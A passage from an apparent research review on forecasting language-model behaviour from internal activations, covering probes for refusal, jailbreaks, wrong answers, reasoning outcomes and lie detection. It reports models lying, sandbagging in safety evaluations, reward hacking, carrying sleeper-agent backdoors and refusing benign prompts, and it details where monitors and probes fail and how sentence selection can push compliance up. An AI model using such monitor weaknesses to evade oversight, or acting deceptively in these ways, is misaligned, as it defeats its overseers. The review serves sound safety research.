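| The same, on KnownUnknown | 15% | over 90% |
| Whether its output breaks a required JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |

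They also tried to forecast whether the model would be unsure of its answer, judging this by either the model's stated confidence or the probability it assigned to its own tokens. The probes typically made confident forecasts on only about 4% of prompts.

Their largest experiment used a probe to forecast the answer a model reaches after a chain of thought. On 27 datasets covering tasks such as sentiment classification, topic classification and fact checking, the system skipped the reasoning whenever the probe could forecast the answer with confidence. This cut the computation used for generation by 65% on average, and the largest loss of accuracy was 1.34 percentage points. Average accuracy rose slightly, which Ashok and May explain by the probe's tendency to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model gets wrong, where a different answer may be right.

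These results are useful for saving compute, but they are weaker evidence that a probe can forecast something hidden. Whether a model will call a film review positive depends mostly on whether the review is positive, and an ordinary text classifier can usually detect that. The preprint includes no comparison with such a classifier. The forecast also became available late in the prompt. In a test on one reading-comprehension dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped near the final tokens.

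To decide when a probe is confident enough, Ashok and May draw on conformal prediction, a general method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate. The method needs validation cases that played no part in training. For each case, the researcher computes

s = 1 − (the probability the classifier gave to the true label)

so that s is large when the classifier did badly. For an error rate α and n validation cases, the researcher sorts the values of s and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounding up. For a new prompt, the method returns every label whose own value, 1 minus its probability, is no larger than this cut-off.

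With 19 validation cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 18th smallest value. Suppose it is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier assigns a prompt probabilities of 0.9 for "refuse" and 0.1 for "comply", the method returns only "refuse". If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it returns both labels, and the system has to wait for the model to respond.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 validation cases, its value of s is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18, which guarantees that the returned labels include the true one at least 90% of the time. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Exchangeability fails when users start sending different kinds of prompts, as attackers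 do deliberately when they invent a new jailbreak.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to all prompts together, not to the subset that get a single label. Out of 100 prompts, the method might return both labels for 60 and a single label for 40, and 10 of the single labels might be wrong. The returned labels then include the true one for 90 of the 100 prompts, as guaranteed, but a quarter of the single-label predictions are wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply to failures separately, so when failures are rare, a classifier can meet it and still miss every one.

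The experiments in Ashok and May's preprint instead use the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on the validation set are right. If no threshold achieves this, the probe makes no predictions. This rule does target the accuracy of definite predictions, but the counting argument no longer applies, because a threshold chosen for its results on the validation set may have done well there by luck. A guarantee would need a safety margin to allow for this. In the JSON test, the share of correct predictions fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target.

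The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds an early-warning system that reduces jailbreaking by 91%. This result is hard to judge because the abstract doesn't say how many harmless requests the system also stopped, and a system that refused every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%. The preprint's test on WildJailbreak gives a rough idea of how often such a system might be wrong. The probe made confident forecasts on 83% of the prompts, and up to a tenth of those forecasts could have been wrong, or about 8 in every 100 prompts. Some of these errors would be missed jailbreaks and others would be false alarms, but the preprint doesn't give the split. The split matters because a forecaster can be right about most refusals and still miss the attacks that succeed, as Luo and colleagues' results suggest.

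### Forecasting wrong answers

Ashok and May also tried to forecast whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, but their probes performed close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe can only use knowledge that the model's activations already encode, so it can't detect a mistake that the model itself can't detect.

The two-option format of the questions may be part of the reason, because a model that guesses will still be right half the time. Suppose a model reliably answers 100 questions correctly and guesses on another 100. The best possible forecaster could separate the two groups but not predict which guesses would be wrong, so its AUROC would be 0.833. Guessing therefore lowers the maximum AUROC but leaves it far above chance, so it doesn't fully explain the result.

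Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) had more success with open-ended questions, chosen to make lucky guesses unlikely. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at temperature zero. Their probe was the difference between the mean activations before correct answers and before wrong ones, taken at the last token of the question. They trained it on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and tested it on other subjects without retraining.

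They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a text classifier trained on the same right-or-wrong labels, which read each question as a vector from OpenAI's text-embedding model. The other was the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. These are the AUROCs for the two Llama models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test questions | 8B, probe | 8B, text classifier | 8B, stated confidence | 70B, probe | 70B, text classifier | 70B, stated confidence |
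|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.502 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years | 0.722 | 0.630 | 0.499 | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Cities | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.500 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Simple sums | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.623 | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Olympic medals | 0.680 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| GSM8K | 0.534 | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

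On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On new subjects the probe did better, beating the text classifier on birth years, cities and simple sums for all six models and on Olympic medals for five. Testing on TriviaQA alone would have suggested that the activations added nothing. Presumably the text classifier had learned which trivia topics a model tends to get wrong, which was little help in predicting whether it could name the country a small town is in. The activations may reflect something closer to how reliably the model can answer questions about the subject, which is useful across many kinds of factual questions.

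Other observations fit that reading. Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format, and those questions had some of the lowest probe scores. Wrong answers with very high scores were often near misses. Mistral 7B, for instance, put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. The probe also did reasonably well with only 160 examples and matched its full performance with 2,560.

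The probe failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601 across the six models, and neither alternative did better than about 0.6. More trivia questions didn't help. The probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure. A word problem takes several steps, and knowing the relevant facts doesn't ensure that the model will combine them correctly.

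The prompt activations do contain some information about success on GSM8K. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate probe on each dataset, every probe gave decent results on held-out questions from its own dataset. The direction learned from trivia was the wrong one for maths problems. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular to one another, which suggests that some of these probes had learned cues specific to a dataset instead of a general sign that the model would be right.

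### Forecasting the activations of the answer

A probe for a particular behaviour, such as refusing or answering wrongly, needs labelled examples of that behaviour. Another approach is to forecast the model's activations during its answer, then apply any probe to the forecast. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took a step in this direction by using probes to predict aspects of an answer's structure and content before the model began to write it. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) goes further and predicts the average activation over the whole answer, a vector of 4,096 numbers at one middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B.

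They trained on 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and sampled four answers to each at temperature 1. A point forecast predicts the average of the answer activations across rollouts, while a distribution forecast also predicts how they vary. The difference matters for rare failures. Suppose a linear probe scores nine rollouts of one prompt at −2 each and the tenth at 8, and scores all ten rollouts of another prompt at −1 each. The average is −1 for both prompts, but only the first has a rollout above zero, where the probe would raise an alarm. A good distribution forecast can distinguish the two prompts, but a point forecast can't.

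He and Jiralerspong built two forecasters of each kind. For point forecasts they used a linear map from the last prompt token's activation and a multilayer perceptron that read a compressed version of the whole prompt's activations. For distributions, they either placed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread around the perceptron's forecast or trained a flow model, a network that turns random noise into sample activations. They measured the point forecasts by

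R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of always predicting the overall average)

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the overall average. On new prompts from the same source, the linear map reached 0.784 and the perceptron 0.874. The linear map was better with little data but stopped improving much earlier. On WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour in AI models, the perceptron scored 0.731 without having trained on it. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, it scored 0.684.

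Increasing the number of prompts helped more than sampling more answers to each one. With 100,000 prompts, going from two answers per prompt to eight raised the perceptron's R² from 0.847 to 0.867, and doubling to sixteen added only 0.003. On prompts from the training source, the two distribution forecasts, the Gaussian and the flow model, ranked prompts fairly well by how much their answers varied, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.69, but they predicted about 1.5 and 1.3 times the true variation. On WeirdChat, both predicted nearly twice the true variation.

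A high R² doesn't guarantee a good forecast of misbehaviour. Much of the variation in answer activations probably comes from the answer's topic, language and length, and a forecaster could predict these while missing a lie. He and Jiralerspong therefore trained linear probes on the activations of real WeirdChat answers, using labels from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and applied them to the forecasts. For comparison, they trained direct probes to predict the same labels from the prompt's activations. The test covered four groups of behaviour: all the target behaviours together, safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability.

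The perceptron's forecast beat the direct probe in all four groups on the main measure, which scores how well a detector catches failures without flagging many harmless answers, though some of the gains were small. On AUROC, at least one of the four forecasters beat the direct probe in every group, but the best forecaster was different each time, so part of that advantage may come from picking the best of four. Forecasting the whole distribution didn't consistently improve on the perceptron's point forecast, despite its theoretical advantage for rare failures.

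Since the forecast is computed from the prompt's activations, it can't contain more information about the answer than they do. Its advantage over the direct probe must come from how it was trained. The direct probe learned from the labelled answers to about 1,600 WeirdChat prompts, while the forecaster also learned from 500,000 prompts that needed no labels. Training on unlabelled prompts could be valuable in practice, because labelled examples of real misbehaviour are much scarcer than ordinary conversations.

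He and Jiralerspong also forecast one model's answers from another model's activations. A perceptron trained on 100,000 prompts predicted Qwen3.5-9B's average answer activations with an R² of 0.806 from the activations of the older Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.856 from Qwen3.5-9B's own. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, R² was 0.819 from Qwen2.5's activations and 0.846 from Gemma's own. Qwen2.5 processes the prompt well but has no access to the other model's internal state, so most of what the forecasters could predict was available to a different model from the prompt. Using the target's own activations raised R² by 0.05 for Qwen3.5 and by less than 0.03 for Gemma 4.

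These figures are for average activations. A model's own activations might matter more for a behaviour peculiar to that model, such as a hidden goal from its training, but the experiment doesn't test this. For Gemma 4, the forecasters were also poor at predicting which prompts would get the most varied answers. The Gaussian's rank correlation was about zero, and the flow model's was only 0.37 even with Gemma's own activations as input.

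## Forecasting the outcome from partial reasoning

At the end of prefill, a forecaster can at best know how often a prompt leads to failure. Once the model starts writing its chain of thought, the forecaster can also use the tokens sampled so far. Suppose a prompt fails in 30% of rollouts. In half of the rollouts, the model's opening reasoning raises the failure probability to 50%, and in the other half it lowers it to 10%. The lowest expected squared error that any forecast can achieve then falls from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before the opening to (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9)/2 = 0.17 after it.

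A model can be said to have "already decided" at a given point in its reasoning if the probability of failure from there is close to 0 or 1, so that nearly all continuations end the same way. Researchers can measure this by sampling many continuations, while a probe's accuracy is only indirect evidence for it.

### One reading per sentence

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had made these models by fine-tuning safety-trained models on reasoning traces, which weakened their refusals. Chan and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and cut each chain of thought after every sentence. They generated a new answer from each partial chain, and an automatic judge labelled it safe or unsafe. For s1.1-7B, the 313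 requests in the StrongReject benchmark produced 10,263 pairs of partial reasoning and answer.

The probe used the top layer's activation at the last token before the cut. To limit overfitting, the researchers reduced each activation to 50 principal components, the weighted sums of its coordinates that vary most across the training examples. They then fitted a logistic regression to those 50 numbers, so the probe is still linear.

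They scored it by F1, with safe answers as the positive class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of answers flagged as safe that really are safe, and recall is the share of safe answers that get the flag. Suppose 25 of 100 answers are safe, and the probe flags 30 answers, 19 of them correctly. Precision is 63%, recall is 76% and F1 is 69%, while 11 of the 75 harmful answers pass as safe. Other combinations of precision and recall give the same F1 but let more or fewer harmful answers pass, so F1 is a poor guide to how many failures a monitor would miss.

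On StrongReject with s1.1-7B, the probe had an F1 of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text of the reasoning, and 27.0 for guessing. The table below also gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds instead of one. Each text column shows the score of whichever text monitor did best.

| Model and benchmark | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, area | Best text monitor, area |
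|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

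On the two R1 models, the probe has the higher F1, but a text classifier has the larger area under the curve. The difference in area is negligible for the Qwen version but not for the Llama version. The text classifiers used on these two models detect whether the reasoning itself is harmful, and they were not trained on what the models went on to do. Their thresholds were probably wrong for forecasting the outcome, so part of the probe's lead in F1 may come from its better-placed threshold.

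Chan and colleagues fine-tuned one text classifier, ModernBERT, on the outcomes, and it scored only 43.6 on StrongReject with s1.1-7B. They also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1, which would have been a stronger baseline, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it.

People found the task hard too. Seven computer science graduate students predicted the outcome of 60 chains of thought. The group that first saw 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and the group that saw none averaged 57. A probe trained on the same 100 examples beat both groups. Some students relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", but said afterwards that neither was consistently related to the answer.

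### Prior and foresight

Chan and colleagues call the number of sentences already written the "prior" and the number still to come the "foresight". A reading after sentence 20 of a 70-sentence chain has a prior of 20 and a foresight of 50.

They first trained a separate probe for each combination of prior and foresight, using s1.1-7B with a budget of 4,000 reasoning tokens. With a prior of 30 to 40 sentences, F1 stayed around 50 to 60 even at a foresight of 50. With a prior of five sentences or fewer, it fell to between 35 and 40 for distant outcomes. They then tested probes trained only at zero foresight, where the label is the answer the model gives immediately after its reasoning is cut off. These predicted the later outcome better than the probes trained directly on that outcome.

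Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's stance is largely settled early and then carries over. The amount of training data could also contribute, because each combination of prior and foresight has at most one example per chain of thought, while a zero-foresight probe can train on every cut.

A developer who sets the reasoning budget knows roughly what share of the reasoning is complete. On s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 for the final answer rose in nearly a straight line, from about 50 with no reasoning seen to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The line was the same for budgets of 500 and 4,000 tokens, but on the R1 models the scores levelled off. Since guessing scores 27, nearly half of the probe's eventual advantage on s1.1-7B was available before the model began reasoning. The steady rise afterwards suggests that not every outcome is fixed in the first few sentences, although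 the probe may just be bad at detecting early decisions.

### The first reasoning token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that whether a model refuses is mostly settled very early. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 6,750 benign ones that models often refuse by mistake. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. A logistic regression on 100 principal components of the top layer's activations at the first reasoning token predicted that vote with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%.

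Those AUROCs are for harmful and benign prompts separately. With the two mixed, they ranged from 0.90 to 0.97, as expected, since recognising a harmful prompt already helps to predict a refusal. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions within the prompt. The signal was weak until near the end of the prompt, where it rose sharply, as in Ashok and May's reading-comprehension test.

A control text classifier trained only on the identity of the first reasoning token did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on the mixed prompts. This shows that the probe isn't just detecting which word the model wrote, though that explanation was already unlikely. On Olmo-3 the control scored exactly 0.500 with no variation, as it would if every chain of thought opened with the same word. The control doesn't use the prompt, so a classifier trained on the prompt might still do as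 well as the probe.

### Continuation variance

Ri and colleagues' second experiment doesn't depend on a probe. For each prompt they sampled eight chains of thought and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, then

continuation variance = average over the cut chains of 4q(1 − q)

If seven of the eight answers are refusals, q is 0.875 and the chain contributes 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44. If all eight agree, it contributes 0. An even split contributes the maximum, 1. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give 0.875 on average, because they don't always split evenly. In all four models, the measured value was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point.

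This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it measures what the model does. But a fair coin is a generous baseline, because a low refusal rate also produces low variance. Qwen3-8B refused only 6% of the main set of benign prompts. If every one of those prompts had the same 6% chance of refusal and the reasoning made no difference, the expected continuation variance would be only 4 × 0.06 × 0.94 × 7/8, or about 0.20. For Phi-4-Reasoning, which refused 38.5% of them, the same calculation gives 0.83, so a value below 0.2 is much more informative there. Even then, a low average doesn't mean that every outcome is fixed. An average of 0.2 is what one would get if 23% of the cut chains were coin tosses and the rest were completely fixed.

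The measure also depends on how the model continues from the cut. If it resumes reasoning and all eight rollouts still agree, the outcome is settled. If it has to answer at once, as the procedure seems to require, the agreement only shows what the model would do if stopped there. It could refuse in all eight rollouts at the 20% cut and comply in all eight at the 60% cut, and the variance would be zero at both.

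Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, so reasoning usually didn't change it. With reasoning, three models complied more often with both harmful and benign requests, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often, so no model improved overall.

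### Has the model already decided?

A probe that predicts the outcome perfectly at the first token does not necessarily show that the model has made a choice that reasoning could have changed. Some prompts are easy, and Ri and colleagues themselves warn that the right response may be obvious from the start. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The probes were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

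Recognising harm also differs from deciding to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracks the verbalised "thoughts" of a medical model while it reads an unsafe request and while it answers. In the 14 requests that the model refused, safety concerns appeared during reading in 11, but refusal language appeared in only 5. By the time the model answered, refusal language had appeared in all 14. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared and the model complied anyway. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an early probe could be detecting the concern rather than the decision.

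If the reasoning helps determine the outcome, a probe should improve relative to a prompt classifier as the reasoning proceeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared the two for models that choose whether to intervene or abstain. Probes outperformed a word-based classifier reading the prompt only modestly before the reasoning, but substantially after it.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of failure throughout a model's reasoning. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, cut each response after every sentence, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on six behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests. Depending on the model and behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to different outcomes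 across the initial ten responses. Not all of these prompts had a failure probability near 50%, since a prompt with a 5% failure probability will show both outcomes in ten tries about 40% of the time.

For one harmful request, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied in 70% of continuations when its reasoning began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40% when it began "Alright, so I need to". Neither opening contains an argument for or against the request. After the first sentence, the model could still either comply or refuse.

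This is compatible with low continuation variance. For example, on a given prompt, four of Ri and colleagues' eight chains might lead to refusal every time and the other four to compliance every time. The variance at the 20% cut would be zero, even though refusal and compliance were equally likely before the reasoning started. The first fifth of the reasoning would have settled the outcome, perhaps only through its wording.

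Kortukov and colleagues also used a probe to choose what the model wrote. At each step they sampled several candidate sentences and kept the one for which the probe's prediction of a given behaviour was highest or lowest. Without this selection, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with 70.2% of harmful requests. Selecting for less compliance lowered the rate to 29.0%, and selecting for more raised it to 89.5%. The model proposed every sentence itself, so many of its outcomes were still open when it began to reason. But the method also selects sentences in the answer, so the reasoning may not account for the whole effect.

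A probe reading taken partway through the reasoning can predict the wrong outcome. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a probe's refusal score in several poorly aligned reasoning models. The score stayed high through the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning in a fixed format, and the models complied. A forecast based on the score halfway through would have wrongly predicted refusals.

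The probe's training may partly explain this result. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so during reasoning it may have detected a harmful topic rather than refusal, as Luo and colleagues' first classifier did with jailbreaks. The probe's training less easily explains the models' behaviour. The models refused more often when Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made them answer, and more reasoning also led to more compliance in three of Ri and colleagues' four models.

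### Reasoning text that does not affect the outcome

The reasoning text often reads as though the outcome were still open even when it is already settled. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of rollouts switched from one leaning to the other at least once. For every switch, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after.

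The refusal rate didn't change significantly in 71% to 92% of switches, depending on the model. About three quarters of all switches came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. A comparison with 100 answers on each side could easily miss a change from 50% to 60%, so some of the switches that seemed to have no effect probably had a small one. Of the switches with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning models rarely explore an unsafe line of thought and then recover from it.

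The same thing happens with ordinary questions. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. The answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The 32% figure depends on the mix of tasks, since the answer almost never changed when the model was choosing a software tool. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options of a history question three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%.

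Some apparent changes of mind are real. Steps that backtrack or reconsider were less than half as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout as in other chains. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also found that, in nearly all the models tested, the probability of the eventual answer rose as the model was given more of its own reasoning. When a request is harmful, a sentence such as "this is illegal, I should refuse" may appear after the model is already almost certain to comply.

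### Larger models and other failures

The models in these experiments on harmful requests have at most 32 billion parameters, and within that range size doesn't seem to matter much. The probe beat the text monitors on F1 for all three sizes of s1.1, though the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest score. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted harmful answers from the prompt and reasoning of seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Taking the maximum of learned features over all the tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone.

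The choice of token may explain some of the disagreement about how early probes can predict an outcome. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' tests, a last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. In Ri and colleagues' models, refusals and compliance were well separated at the first reasoning token and at the end, but much less so in the middle. A low score in the middle of reasoning may therefore mean only that the chosen token is uninformative.

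Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes scored highly, but much of the forecast may come from recognising a harmful topic. Probes trained to recognise harmful content in a fixed template did nearly as well as probes trained on the models' own outcomes. The probes also transferred unevenly. On Aegis, another safety dataset, a probe trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.875 on Qwen3-4B but only 0.307 on Gemma 4 12B.

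For much larger models, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Boppana and colleagues found that MMLU answers were readable earlier in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, than in smaller models trained on its outputs. A larger model knows more of the answers without reasoning, so the same questions are easier for it. A larger model might also decide immediately how to respond to more harmful requests, but these results don't establish that. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker in GPT-OSS-120B than in DeepSeek-R1.

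Kortukov and colleagues made the widest comparison, covering six behaviours. Three involved free-form answers: complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in the text the model was supposed to process, and siding with users whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong. The other three were multiple-choice questions about short-term reward, self-preservation and wealth. Linear probes read at the end of each sentence picked the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, with scores above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Some of these readings came from the answer itself, where the behaviour is already visible, which probably raised the scores a little.

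The probes' probability estimates were off by an average of 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form behaviours and 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice ones. A probe that is off by 0.3 cannot distinguish an even chance of failure from a likely failure.

Probes trained only on final answers predicted these behaviours much less well early in the reasoning, and the gap narrowed towards the end. A probe with excellent scores on finished answers may therefore forecast poorly. This is consistent with the success of Chan and colleagues' zero-foresight probes, which were trained on activations from the reasoning.

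Other failures have been studied less. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports correlational evidence that signs of reward hacking often appear early in the reasoning and persist. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) examined models that reason in vectors instead of words. In one test condition, the early vectors resembled those of misaligned reasoning, but the later ones moved back towards normal and the output was harmless, so an alarm based on the early vectors could have been false.

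## Detecting lies and hidden goals

A model's answer shows whether it refused a request, but whether it lied also depends on what it believed. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex.

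This definition doesn't require an intention to mislead. *Telling FIBS* uses a similar one for what it calls knowing falsehoods. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Lying and strategic deception can each occur without the other. A model that hides a goal from an auditor by careful omission is deceiving strategically without lying, and a model that plays a villain in a story may say false things without deceiving anyone.

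### Why belief is hard to verify

Testing a deception detector requires correctly labelled examples, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have them for strategic deception. They treat a belief as something people attribute to a system to predict its behaviour. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen table, it presumably believes there is food on it. This inference works because people know roughly what dogs want. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so its actions reveal much less about its beliefs.

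A chatbot also takes hardly any actions apart from making statements. We can tell that a person didn't believe the cupboard was empty if they say it is and then take biscuits out of it, but when a chatbot says opposite things in two conversations, it isn't obvious which one it believes.

Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. An opossum plays dead when threatened, probably without any idea of what the predator will conclude. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may also be acting by reflex. A poker player, by contrast, would stop bluffing if the opponent had seen the cards. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend changing what the other party seems to know and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

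Other apparent lies may be role-play. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the President, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have prompted these guesses, so they don't establish what Gemini believed while playing the agent.

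A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, and in the MASK scenarios a single message telling the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to stop. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, it isn't lying when it says so, even though it gives a different answer without the prompt.

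Researchers can't avoid these problems by questioning the model more thoroughly, because a model that keeps up a lie will lie when answering those questions too. They have to look elsewhere for evidence of what the model believes, such as in its reasoning or in another conversation. As Cooney and colleagues point out, this makes verifying a belief a kind of lie detection. A test set can contain only lies that researchers have already exposed, so it probably leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

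*Telling FIBS* accepts any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something. The transcript may contain clear evidence, such as a tool result showing that a file no longer exists. The model may answer consistently until something in the prompt pushes it towards a different answer. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact. The paper uses the term "contextual" for falsehoods that the transcript exposes, and its training data contain only these. It calls the rest "introspective". A monitor that reads only the transcript can't reliably detect introspective falsehoods, because two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying.

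### Early results

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported some of the highest early scores. A probe built from the single question "Are you a helpful AI?" predicted whether the sleeper agents described earlier would write insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. The same method correctly found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

But questions about unrelated facts worked almost as well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the main sources of variation in the middle-layer activations, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of how it had trained the models. Smith and colleagues add that the models may have been acting on a conditioned reflex. If so, the probes detected a trigger,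 and their scores are weak evidence of how well probes detect lies.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using factual statements preceded by instructions to be either honest or deceptive. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, they tested the probes on a model that concealed insider trading and on one that deliberately underperformed in safety evaluations. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

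Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be a score that only 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of all tokens in the harmless responses exceed. Suppose 98 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 4. Only about 0.1% of the tokens score above 0, so the code's threshold would be 0, and 2% of the responses would exceed it. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies from 96% to 73.2%, but did not change how the probe ranked the responses.

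*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covered both models told to lie and models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Apollo's and a method that asks the model unrelated questions both performed near chance in many settings. Some of the labels are doubtful. In one setting, a user who claims to be building a bioweapon asks the model a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge. The model counts as lying if it picks a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right, so an error in the answer key can cause an honest answer to be labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, though the checking model also makes mistakes.

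Even with a correct answer key, a wrong answer may not be a lie. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this setting on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain this, and the prompt had demanded a single letter, so the model may have been trying to refuse within the required format.

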